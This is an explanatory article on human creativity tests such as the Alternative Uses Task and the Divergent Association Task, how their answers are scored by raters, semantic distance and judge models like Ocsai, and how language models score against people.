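# Measuring machine creativity with divergent-thinking tests and judge models

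## What creativity tests measure in people

The Alternative Uses Task (AUT) is a test of creative thinking in which a person reads the name of a common object, such as a brick, and lists uses for it other than the obvious one. Holding a door open, weighing down papers and breaking a window come to mind quickly. It takes longer to think of heating the brick in an oven and wrapping it in a towel to warm a bed, or grinding it into red pigment. Psychologists treat answers like the last two as signs of creative ability and convert each person's list into scores.

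From the 1950s on, psychologists devised divergent-thinking tests to compare people with one another. Since about 2022, AI researchers have also given these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' scores with people's. They have also had language models grade stories, including stories by other models. How much any of these scores has to do with creativity depends first on what the tests measured in people.

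### Creativity and divergent thinking

Psychologists who define creativity usually require a creative idea to be both original and effective. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on creativity describes originality, or novelty, as how uncommon, different or surprising a solution is, and effectiveness as whether it suits the task or has value for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" and "appropriate" as other terms used for effectiveness in the literature, and adds that experimenters often give no definition.

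A use for a brick can be effective but unoriginal, like building a wall, or original but useless, like eating it. Original ideas can also become common as the world changes. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone, which was a rare answer a decade earlier but had become one of the most common.

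Most of the tests are based on the American psychologist J. P. Guilford's distinction between divergent and convergent thinking. In his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Guilford described abilities that he thought creative people have, such as producing many varied and original ideas. Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to a question that has no single right answer, while convergent thinking is working towards the one correct answer, as people do in intelligence tests. In *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity*, Prochazkova, Lippelt and colleagues (2018) note that every available creativity task draws on both to some degree. For example, someone who lists uses for a towel still has to keep the question in mind and check each idea against it.

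### Four tests

Guilford and three colleagues designed the forerunner of the AUT in 1954 to measure what they called "flexibility of thinking". Mind Garden, the test's publisher, says on its *Alternate Uses* page that the published version has six items, each naming an object and its ordinary use, such as "brick (used for building)". The test taker writes down up to six other uses for each object, and the whole test takes about eight minutes. An answer counts if the use is possible for the object, differs from the printed one and is not too vague.

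Researchers vary this procedure. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) gave 151 people in the United States three minutes per object to think of uses for a fork and a rope. They asked for ideas that would strike others as clever, unusual or humorous, and said the ideas could be silly and did not have to be practical. These instructions drop most of the definition's effectiveness requirement, whereas the publisher's rule keeps some of it by requiring that a use be possible.

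The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, by the psychologist E. Paul Torrance, combine open-ended verbal and drawing tasks. In the verbal part, people may have to suggest improvements to a toy, find unusual uses for an everyday object, or work out the consequences of an impossible event. The events Hubert and colleagues used included humans no longer needing sleep and humans walking on their hands.

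In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which Olson and colleagues introduced, people write ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, in all their meanings. Proper names and technical terms are not allowed. Half of the people in the first sample finished in under a minute and a half. Software calculates the score from how unrelated the words are, and the average is between 75 and 80. One participant's list began with arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body, and scored 50. A list with hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95. People who score under 50 have often misread the task and written opposites such as day and night, which are closely related words. Olson and colleagues drew on two theories of creativity. One theory is that creative people can recall remote ideas more easily, and the other is that they are better at suppressing obvious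 associations. Either ability would help with this task, so a high score does not favour one theory over the other.

The idea of remote associations goes back to Sarnoff Mednick, who built the Remote Associates Test on it in 1962. The test taker sees three words and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them. One item in *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* gives widow, bite and monkey, and the solution is spider. Each item has one solution, so the test measures convergent thinking and can be marked with only an answer key. It is still in use. *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* (2026) paired it with the DAT and allowed 15 seconds for each triplet, such as cream, skate and water (ice).

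### Four scores from one list

Psychologists have four classic scores for a list of uses. Fluency is the number of valid answers. Flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into. *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* counts folding a sheet of paper into a hat and using it for origami as one category, and writing a note on it as another. Elaboration is the amount of detail. For example, Prochazkova and colleagues give one point for using a brick to keep a door from slamming shut, and a second for adding that it is windy. Hubert and colleagues measured elaboration by counting words.

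Originality is how uncommon, remote or clever an answer is, which are slightly different qualities. Prochazkova and colleagues gave points to answers that few other participants had written. The *Millennials* study had three raters judge each answer on a scale from 1 to 5. A bizarre answer that makes no sense could score high for rarity but low with the raters.

Suppose that someone asked for uses for a brick writes "doorstop", "paperweight", "bookend", and "heat it in the oven, wrap it in a towel and put it in a cold bed". The fluency score is four. Flexibility is perhaps two, because the first three uses all depend on the brick's weight. The last answer accounts for nearly all the elaboration and most of the originality. A high originality total can also simply reflect fluency, because a person who writes thirty answers has more chances of hitting on a rare one than a person who writes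 five. The DAT avoids this problem by asking everyone for the same number of words.

### Correlation, reliability and validity

The case for a test like the DAT rests largely on correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other, so an r of .5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation.

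A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Fifty people took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, and their two scores correlated at .73. The items within a test should also rank people similarly. Psychologists measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which gets closer to 1 the more the items agree. *The impact of binaural beats on creativity* reports an alpha of .85 for a 30-item Dutch Remote Associates Test. Human scoring adds another source of error. Prochazkova and colleagues had two raters score every AUT list and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa in the two sessions was .97 and .94 for fluency, but only .25 and .32 for originality and .34 and .25 for flexibility, even though the paper calls flexibility the most reliable of the four scores. Raters can easily count answers, but they often disagree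 about what is original or where one category ends and the next begins.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers claim it measures. A reliable test can still lack it, just as a bathroom scale gives steady readings but can't measure height. Psychologists usually check whether a test's results agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same quality. In Olson and colleagues' first sample, the DAT correlated at .50 with originality on the AUT among 57 people selected for following the instructions closely. The correlation was .32 over the whole sample and .32 again in a second sample. It fell to .13 in a third study, where the AUT asked for only one use for each of two objects. The researchers attributed the drop to the cruder test, which is plausible.

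They conclude that the DAT agrees with established creativity measures at least as well as those measures agree with each other. The figures mostly support this, but the standard is weak because some of the established measures barely correlate. One of them, the Bridge-the-Associative-Gap Task, asks people to find a word that links two others, such as neck for giraffe and scarf. In the two unscreened samples, its scores correlated with AUT originality at just .21 and .09. Flexibility and originality on the AUT, by contrast, correlated at between .77 and .90, so highly that they hardly seem to measure separate abilities.

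Another check is to compare groups that should differ in creativity. *The psychology of professional and student actors* (Dumas, Doherty and Organisciak, 2020) tested 104 professional actors, 100 acting students and 92 non-acting adults on divergent thinking and many other traits. High originality was among the traits that distinguished the professionals. A valid creativity test should produce such a difference, but a test of practice with words might too.

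### Creative potential and creative products

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the creative person from the creative product, and within the person it distinguishes potential from achievement. Potential covers the traits, abilities and expertise that make creative work more likely, while achievement is work that someone has already done, from everyday ingenuity to eminence. Divergent-thinking tests measure potential. People's scores on them are only weakly linked to creative achievement, and Hubert and colleagues say that a high score does not guarantee it.

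The DAT best shows the difference between measuring a person's creative ability and judging the creativity of their answers. A list such as "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" matters only as evidence about the person who wrote it. Someone who can find seven such unrelated words in a minute and a half presumably searches memory widely, which should help in writing a story or solving a design problem. The score ranks this person against others who did the same task, but it doesn't show that the answers themselves are creative work. In Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson similarly said that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

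### Why AI researchers took up the tests

These tests are well suited to language models. They are short and, apart from the drawing tasks, consist entirely of text, so a researcher can paste the instructions into a chat window. Hubert and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 exactly the same DAT instructions as their human participants. Most of the tests are open-ended, which suits programs that write at length, and there is no answer key for a model to reproduce. Most importantly, thousands of people have already taken them. In *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Tang and Kejriwal (2024) reviewed psychological tests on language models and included only studies that used established tests, or variants of them, and had a human baseline, because these allow a clear comparison.

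These tests do not fit machines perfectly. A three-minute limit does not constrain a program that can write a hundred uses for a rope in seconds. Hubert and colleagues therefore asked each GPT-4 session for as many ideas as its matched human participant had produced. Participant 52 had produced six, so they asked session 52 for six. This is a sensible control, but it rules out comparing fluency. They also treated 151 separate chat sessions as 151 participants, although differences between the sessions' scores show how much one model's answers vary from run to run, rather than how much individuals differ, as the human scores do.

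### Terms from machine learning

That the sessions differ at all is due to sampling. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) a probability, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives word i the raw score z_i, the probability of that word at temperature T is

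p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate words have raw scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the first about 2.7 times as often as the second at a temperature of 1. The ratio is about 7.4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 1.6 at 2. Low temperatures therefore give much the same answer on every run, while high ones give more variety and more nonsense.

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good replies. Without it, a model has only learnt to continue web pages, so it might follow a question about bricks with more exam questions.

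An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text. Software learns embeddings so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them. It is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Semantic distance is one minus cosine similarity, and the DAT multiplies it by 100. On that scale, the pairs in the list of body parts are 36 to 63 apart, and the pairs in the hippo list are 85 to 114 apart.

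A judge model is a language model that researchers prompt or train to grade or compare texts. A reward is a number that a training program assigns to a model's output, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. When the reward is a judge model's grade, training favours whatever raises the grade, whether or not a human reader would find the text any better.

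## How answers to a creativity test are scored

Suppose someone taking the AUT writes that you could heat a brick in the oven, wrap it in a towel and put it in a cold bed. Researchers commonly score the originality of an answer like this in four ways. They can count how many other people had the same idea, ask trained raters to grade it, have software measure how far its words are from "brick" in meaning, or use a language model to predict what raters would say. The scores can differ considerably, and each depends on decisions that are easy to miss in a published average.

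### Deciding which answers count

Someone first has to remove answers that are incomplete, nonsensical or too vague. Invalid answers left in raise the fluency score, and scoring software may rate them as highly original just because they are odd.

Kucwaj and Kroczek, in *ChatGPT as a Competent Enough Judge in Validating Responses*, tested how consistently people decide which answers are valid. Fifty participants gave 1,245 uses for a paperclip, a rubber band and a newspaper, and six judges checked each use against the same five criteria, which included physical plausibility and specificity. The instructions gave "slingshot" as an acceptable use for a rubber band and "weapon" as one that was too vague. The judges accepted 83% of the answers on average, but all six agreed on only 58% of them, so two laboratories could end up scoring different sets of answers from the same participants. GPT-4o,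 given the same criteria, tended to accept the answers that more of the judges had accepted, but the correlation was only moderate (a rank correlation of .44).

### Rarity

To score rarity, a researcher first groups everyone's answers by idea. *MUSERAG* (2025) gives the example of "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight", which are the same use for a brick. The researcher then counts how many people had each idea. If 4 out of 200 people thought of warming a bed, the idea has a frequency of 2%, and a simple originality score is one minus the frequency, or .98. Another version gives a point to every idea that fewer than, say, 5% of people had.

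Grouping answers is partly a matter of opinion. A scorer could put warming a bed in the same group as warming your hands, which would make it look less original, or in a group of its own. Grouping is also tiring, because the scorer has to remember a growing number of groups. The score also depends on who else took the test. Warming a bed with a brick might be a common answer among people who grew up in unheated houses, and in a sample of ten people almost every idea looks rare.

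Rarity is not a meaningful score when one language model supplies hundreds of "participants". If each chat session counts as a person, as in Hubert and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4, the frequency of an idea only shows how likely that model is to produce it at the chosen settings. Suppose that a model suggests warming a bed in 60 out of 100 sessions, and that none of 100 human participants think of it. The idea's frequency is 60% among the sessions, 30% in the combined sample and zero among the people. Comparing the model only with people would give it full marks 60 times for the same idea. The researcher could also make the idea rarer by raising the model's temperature.

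### Human raters

Raters can judge an answer without knowing how many other people gave it. They usually have brief training and then grade each answer from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative). The researcher averages their grades, so if three raters give the bed-warming answer 3, 4 and 5, its score is 4.

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies that used this procedure. Their definitions of a creative answer varied slightly but generally covered both novelty and effectiveness. At least two people rated each answer. The researchers excluded an answer as incomprehensible only if more than half of its raters found it so, because raters often differ in what they know. For example, one rater might not recognise the word "guiro", while another knows it is a musical instrument.

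Averaging the ratings cancels out some of the raters' disagreement. The reliability of the averaged ratings in these studies ranged from .79 to .90, where 1 would mean that disagreement added no error. These figures cannot be compared directly with the low kappas of Prochazkova and colleagues' raters, because kappa measures agreement between two individual raters, while these figures measure the reliability of a group's average.

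The main drawback of using human raters is the labour, since a study with several tasks can easily produce a few thousand answers. Raters disagree more when their workload is heavy, and their own creativity and personality can also affect their grades. For these reasons, psychologists have wanted to automate the scoring.

### Semantic distance

Semantic distance requires no raters or other participants. The software looks up the embeddings of the object's name and the answer, and returns the distance between them. A word that rarely appears in the same contexts as "brick" is far from it and counts as more original, in line with Mednick's idea of remote associations.

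Most answers have several words, so the software needs a rule for combining their distances. It first deletes stop words, such as "the" and "to", which carry little meaning of their own. For the bed-warming answer, this might leave heat, oven, wrap, towel, cold and bed. If their distances from "brick" are .7, .5, .8, .9, .7 and .8, the answer averages .73. A shorter version of the same idea, "bed warmer", scores slightly higher, averaging .75 if "warmer" is at a distance of .7. If the software takes the largest distance instead of the average, the longer version scores higher, by .9 to .8.

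In *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, Yu, Beaty and colleagues proposed using the largest distance. On three datasets with 447 participants in total, they compared it with a common rule that multiplies the words' embeddings together, number by number. Participants' scores correlated with human ratings at .74, .67 and .50 under the largest-distance rule, and at .61, .53 and .40 under the multiplication rule when it used a list of 174 stop words. With a list of 329 stop words, the multiplication rule's correlations rose to .68, .58 and .43, but only the first increase was statistically significant. Stop words can matter this much because the answers are so short.

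These correlations are between people's overall scores, which are less noisy than scores for single answers. For single answers, Patterson, Pronchick and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, put the correlation between semantic distance and human ratings at roughly .12 to .4. It may be this low partly because semantic distance doesn't measure whether a use would work. The word "galaxy", for example, is probably far from "brick" but isn't a use for a brick.

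### The DAT formula

The DAT has no object to measure from, so the software compares the words on the list with each other:

DAT = (100 / P) × Σ (1 − cos(w_i, w_j)).

Here w_i and w_j are the embeddings of two different words, the sum covers every pair of words, and P is the number of pairs. The score is therefore 100 times the average semantic distance between the words. Researchers usually score only the first seven valid nouns of the ten, which form 21 pairs, so a list with up to three misspelt or forbidden words can still be scored.

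A list of three words has three pairs. If their cosine similarities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, so the list scores 80.

The same list would get a different score with a different embedding. If the second embedding gave the three pairs cosines of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the score would drop to 60. Embeddings differ partly because their makers trained them on different texts. For the AUT, Yu and colleagues combined five embeddings, including one based largely on school textbooks and another on subtitles, because each had different strengths and weaknesses. A model's DAT score is therefore comparable with the human average only if the researcher used the same embedding as Olson and colleagues. Even then, the formula measures only distance, so a simple program can maximise the score by searching for words that are far apart.

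### Scorers trained on human ratings

Language models fine-tuned on human ratings have largely replaced semantic distance as scorers. The best known is Ocsai, short for Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on thousands of examples, each with a prompt such as "brick", an answer and a human rating. When the model's predicted rating is wrong, the training program adjusts the model to bring the prediction closer to the human rating. Developers then test such a scorer on answers left out of the training. To score the bed-warming answer, a researcher enters it along with the word "brick", and Ocsai returns a number from 1 to 5.

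According to Open Creativity Scoring, the website that hosts Ocsai, the developers evaluated the system on more than 27,000 answers from nine studies. The site reports a correlation with human ratings of up to .81 and says this approaches the level at which human raters agree with each other. A correlation of .81 accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings, whereas .4, the top of Patterson and colleagues' range for semantic distance, accounts for 16%. Because .81 is the best result, a researcher with new data should expect a lower correlation.

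The site still offers the older tool, semantic distance, but labels it "legacy". The two tools are easy to confuse. Kucwaj and Kroczek, for instance, describe Ocsai as measuring the angle between embeddings, but that is how the older tool works.

Open Creativity Scoring's *Score with Ocsai* lists eleven versions of Ocsai, with base models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1-mini. Version 1.5 added other languages and other tests, with uneven results. According to *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5*, its AUT scores correlated with human ratings at .75 in German and .74 in English, but at .46 in Hebrew and .27 in Arabic. Ocsai 2 is meant to give equivalent answers the same score in every language. Its developers trained the main version on all the data they had, so it could do well on one of their older datasets because its training data included the ratings. They provide a separate version, trained on only part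 of the data, for replicating their published results.

CLAUS, or Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring, is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. It takes the object and the answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. Patterson and colleagues, who introduced CLAUS, claim that it predicts strongly in ten languages. Saretzki and colleagues say that its developers used answers in 12 languages.

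Researchers can also skip the extra training and prompt a general model such as GPT-4 with the instructions they would give human raters. The wording of the prompt can then affect the scores too.

### A comparison on German answers

Saretzki and colleagues tested Ocsai 1.6, GPT-4 and CLAUS on 49,391 German answers that 2,320 people gave for 15 objects. They told GPT-4 to consider novelty and effectiveness and gave it no example ratings. They also scored an English machine translation of every answer. The table shows how closely each scorer matched the average human rating.

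| Scorer | German answers | English translations | Lowest and highest study (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai 1.6 | .66 | .60 | .52 to .79 |
| GPT-4 | .55 | .54 | .34 to .70 |
| CLAUS | .46 | .47 | .36 to .51 |

Ocsai did best, but its correlation of .66 is well below .81 and corresponds to less than half of the variation in the ratings. Its accuracy depended heavily on the object. Ocsai's correlation with the raters was .91 for bricks in one study and .43 for car tyres in another. It also gave consistently lower scores for some objects, including bricks, so a person tested with bricks might seem less original than one tested with spoons.

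The scores clustered on a few values. About 38% of Ocsai's scores for the German answers were exactly 2.3, and 94% of its scores for the translations were exactly 1, 2 or 3. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for grades between 10 and 50 to encourage finer distinctions, but it mostly gave a few round numbers such as 15, 20 and 30. Scores could also change over time and with the number of answers submitted together. The researchers ended up sending GPT-4 one answer at a time, which was slow and expensive.

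Human raters are imperfect too, so it makes sense to compare the software with a single rater. In the five studies with at least three raters, the researchers correlated each rater's grades with the overall ratings. The average correlation was .74 for people, .80 for Ocsai, .74 for GPT-4 and .66 for CLAUS. They conclude that a language model could replace one human rater, but not necessarily a whole panel. That seems right to me only for human answers like these, since the data included no other kind.

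### Whether models agree with each other

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024) used answers written by four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each of five objects (a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip), each model wrote five common uses, five creative ones and five "highly creative" ones, for a total of 300. To get the highly creative uses, the researchers gave the models detailed advice and then pressured them with messages such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?"

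All four models then judged all 300 uses, sometimes by scoring them from 1 to 5 and sometimes by ranking them. Average agreement between pairs of models ranged from .77 to .87. The models' judgements also correlated at .77 to .97 with an expected order, which the researchers call an oracle, that puts the highly creative uses at the top and the common ones at the bottom.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. The oracle is based on the assumption that the prompts worked as intended, not on anyone's ratings of the uses. The researchers also averaged each set of five uses before calculating the correlations, so each correlation compares only 12 averages per object, and averaging hides disagreements about single answers. Common uses are also fairly easy to tell from creative ones. For a cotton swab, one of the common uses was removing earwax, and one of the highly creative ones was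 a miniature mop for a doll's house. Finally, the prompt for the highly creative uses and the judging prompt both defined creativity as being unexpected and practical, so the models may just have recognised answers written to that description.

The researchers also found no sign that models favoured their own answers. All four models gave their highest average score to Claude's highly creative uses, and Claude scored them slightly lower (4.8 out of 5) than GPT-4o and Gemini did. But the set included no human answers, so the study could not show whether the models favour machine answers over human ones.

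Perfect agreement between models would show that their scores are reliable, but not that they are valid. Language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, such as treating an elaborate description as an original idea. In the German data, GPT-4's scores correlated with Ocsai's at .73, which is higher than either scorer's correlation with the human ratings. This could be because the models share a bias, or because the human ratings contain more random error, which would lower their correlation with any other scores. Comparing models with each other can't show which explanation is right.

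### Accuracy on machine answers

Ocsai and CLAUS were fitted to answers written by people, and the correlations of .81 and .66 also come from human answers. The scorers' accuracy on answers written by machines therefore has to be established separately.

There are good reasons to expect a scorer to be less accurate on chatbots' answers than on people's. People who think harder about uses for a brick may also describe their ideas more carefully, so a scorer could predict the ratings partly from the quality of the writing. But a chatbot can describe a dull idea as carefully as a brilliant one, so the writing would no longer be a useful clue. A tendency to give longer answers higher scores would cause a similar problem.

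To check a scorer, a researcher could mix human and machine answers and have people rate them without knowing which are which. A high correlation between the scorer's scores and people's ratings of the machine answers would not be enough, because the scorer could still overrate every machine answer. For example, people might give both groups an average of 3, and the scorer might match their ratings exactly except that it adds half a point to every machine answer. The correlation within each group would still be a perfect 1, because adding the same amount to every score does not change it, but the scorer would give the machine answers an average of 3.5 and the human answers an average of 3.

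## What language models score, and how alike their answers are

In 2022, a group of students beat OpenAI's GPT-3 at thinking of original uses for everyday objects. By 2024, researchers had reported that newer models beat the average person, and most later comparisons have had the same result. The size of the lead depends on the prompt, the model's settings and the people in the comparison. Models also tend to repeat answers from one run to the next, which an average score doesn't show.

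### Early comparisons

*Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (Stevenson, Smal and colleagues, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 42 students at the University of Amsterdam. The students had two minutes per object to list uses for a book, a fork and a tin can. In each of 144 runs, the researchers asked GPT-3 for nine or ten uses. They made the two sets of answers look alike by translating the students' Dutch into English and deleting GPT-3's numbering and stock phrases. Two trained judges then rated the answers without knowing which came from the model.

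The judges rated the students' answers as more original and slightly more surprising, and GPT-3's as more useful. One student suggested using tin cans as wallpaper, or keeping one as a reminder of Andy Warhol. GPT-3 suggested a wind chime and candle holders for an outdoor party. In both groups, the more original answers tended to be less useful, with correlations of −.56 for the students and −.61 for GPT-3. The two groups differed most on usefulness, so giving it the same weight as originality might have put GPT-3 ahead. The students scored higher on originality even though they got minimal instructions, while Stevenson and colleagues had tried several versions of GPT-3, with various prompts and settings, and kept what worked best.

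The title of Koivisto and Grassini's 2023 study states its main result: *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta cite the study in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) as evidence that models often beat the average person but fall short of highly creative people.

GPT-4 did better still in Hubert and colleagues' 2024 study, which compared 151 people with 151 chat sessions and measured originality by semantic distance alone. GPT-4's uses for a fork had an average distance of .84, against .79 for people's, and the gap was wider for a rope (.79 to .68). GPT-4 also led on the two questions about impossible events, by .04 and .06, and on the DAT, by 84.6 to 77.0. The standard deviation of people's DAT scores, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was 6.1, so GPT-4 led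 by about one and a quarter standard deviations, which is large. But neither the instructions nor the scoring required ideas to be useful, so the study did not measure usefulness, the quality on which GPT-3 had done best.

### Fourteen models in 2025

Haase and colleagues gave both tests to 14 models in February and March 2025. For the DAT, they used two prompts, only one of which named the test, and ran each 100 times per model. For the AUT, they used 16 objects and two prompts, one asking for creative, even silly, uses and the other for practical ones. They asked for 100 uses at a time and scored the answers with Ocsai. They then converted the scores to percentiles, so a model at the 60th percentile did better than 60% of people. The table shows the average percentiles of six models.

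| Model | DAT, test named | DAT, not named | AUT, creative | AUT, practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 37.4 | 77.9 | 60.9 |
| o3-mini | 35.7 | 27.1 | 76.8 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.1 | 49.5 | 69.3 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3 | 78.7 | 71.4 | 64.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 48.8 | 47.0 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 22.9 | 33.4 | 71.5 | 63.8 |

All 14 models beat the average person on the AUT, but only seven did on the DAT, even when the prompt named the test. The models' rankings also differed between the tests. GPT-4o and o3-mini had the highest AUT averages with the creative prompt, yet both scored below the average person on the DAT. The AUT percentiles are less certain than the DAT percentiles because the human benchmark came from Hubert and colleagues' participants, who listed uses for only a fork and a rope, and Ocsai gives lower scores for some objects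 than for others.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months. GPT-4o averaged 77.3 on the DAT, well below the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues had reported for GPT-4, but this compares only two models from one company. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the best of the 14 models in 2025 did no better than GPT-4 had in a 2023 study by Cropley, where it averaged the 82.5th percentile. The AUT evidence is weaker. GPT-4o's originality averaged 3.67 out of 5 across five objects, against 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The increase was not statistically significant, but with so few objects, a real improvement of this size could easily miss significance.

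Scores also varied a lot between runs of the same model. GPT-4.5 beat the average person in 94 of its 100 DAT runs, and only Llama 3.3 did so in every run. Testing a model once could therefore give the wrong impression of it. But percentiles exaggerate the variation, because many people score near the average and a small change in score moves a model past a lot of them. GPT-4o's percentiles had a standard deviation of 17 points, but its raw scores had a standard deviation of only 2.9, less than half that of the scores of Hubert and colleagues' human participants.

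Only 3 of the models' 1,061 AUT responses, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human scores. Haase and colleagues conclude that people are about 36 times more likely to produce such ideas, but I don't think the figure supports this.

The 1,061 "responses" are far too few to be single uses, since the researchers asked for 100 at a time. Each is probably a whole list, scored by its average. A long list seldom has an extreme average, because its ordinary ideas offset its best ones. The models could therefore have produced many standout ideas without their list averages reaching the top 10%.

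### Larger samples and newer models

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the DAT, using 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro roughly matched it. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, scored clearly lower than GPT-4. The researchers then added other models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people, which only about one person in five reaches if scores follow a bell curve.

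In October 2026, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, reported DAT results for 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. They wanted to know whether larger models score higher. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these models ranged from 14 million to 2.4 trillion. The researchers collected 700 lists from each one and fitted a curve to the scores, allowing for differences between model families:

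score = constant + 11.37 L − 2.87 L²,

where L is the base-10 logarithm of the model's size. The coefficients only make sense if size is in billions of parameters. On that reading, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 8.5 points, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion adds 2.8. Going from 100 billion to a trillion takes away 3.0.

Zhuo and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, but their curve turns down at just under 100 billion parameters. The downturn doesn't prove that the largest models are worse, because a curve of this shape has to turn somewhere. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are estimates, but the pattern held without those models. A model's family mattered at least as much as its size. At equal size, Mistral's models scored about 12.6 points higher than the Qwen models.

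Models have usually outscored the average person. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models led in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They add that the best people still outscore models in large samples. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) instead calls the findings contradictory, probably because researchers' methods differ.

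### How the design changes the result

Small changes in a prompt can move a model from average to well above average. Haase and colleagues used two DAT prompts that gave the same rules and differed only in whether they named the test. Naming it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile to the 78th, possibly because the name is associated with text about the test in the training data, but lowered the small DeepSeek model's score. On the AUT, GPT-4o ranked first of the 14 models when the prompt asked for creative uses and twelfth when it asked for practical ones. Mistral Nemo ranked first with the practical prompt and eighth with the creative one.

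Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher on the DAT when the prompt told them to vary the words' etymology, and lower when it told them to use opposites. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) uses an AUT prompt that asks for feasible uses for a rope in one to five words, whereas Hubert and colleagues allowed silly ideas of any length. Originality scores from these two prompts can't fairly be compared.

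Two studies found different effects of temperature on GPT-4's DAT scores. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, first had each model always choose the most probable next word. Under this setting, GPT-4 beat 96% of people. Random sampling and higher temperatures raised the other models' scores but not GPT-4's, and made results less stable. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4's scores rose as they increased the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 1.5. At 1.5, it averaged 85.6, which beat 72% of people. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4.

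Those two percentages also show how much the comparison depends on the human sample. The average DAT score was 77.0 among Hubert and colleagues' 151 American participants and 80.9 among the 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions in Zhuo and colleagues' data. GPT-4's score of 84.6 is 7.6 points above the first average but only 3.7 above the second. A model would have to score higher still to match the top half or top tenth of people.

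The number of answers requested could matter too, but none of these researchers varied it on its own. Stevenson and colleagues asked for nine or ten uses, Hubert and colleagues for as many as the matched person had given (about seven on average), and Haase and colleagues for 100. Asking for 100 uses forces a model past the answers it gives most readily, which might produce some rarer ideas but might also fill the list with weak ones.

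### High scores from repeated answers

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from run to run. It can be low even when scores are high. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, the word "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's DAT lists and "elephant" in 60%. "Ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. The DAT doesn't penalise this repetition because it compares words only within each list. Raising GPT-4's temperature reduced the repetition and raised the scores, so the researchers argue that GPT-4's success was not simply due to repeating one good set of words.

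A made-up example shows how a model can beat the average person with every answer and still contribute fewer ideas. Suppose that 100 people each suggest one use for a brick, and raters grade the uses from 1 to 5:

- 60 people give one of five common uses, such as a doorstop, and each of these answers gets a 2.
- 30 people each have a different idea that nobody else has, and these get 2.5.
- 10 people each have a different and better idea, and these get 4.5.

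The human average is 2.4, and the group has produced 45 different ideas. Suppose a researcher then runs a model 100 times. Seventy answers are to grind the brick into pigment, 20 are to warm a bed with it and 10 are to make a sundial, and every answer scores 3.5. Each score is more than a point above the human average, but the model has produced only three different ideas, and all three score lower than the ten best human ideas.

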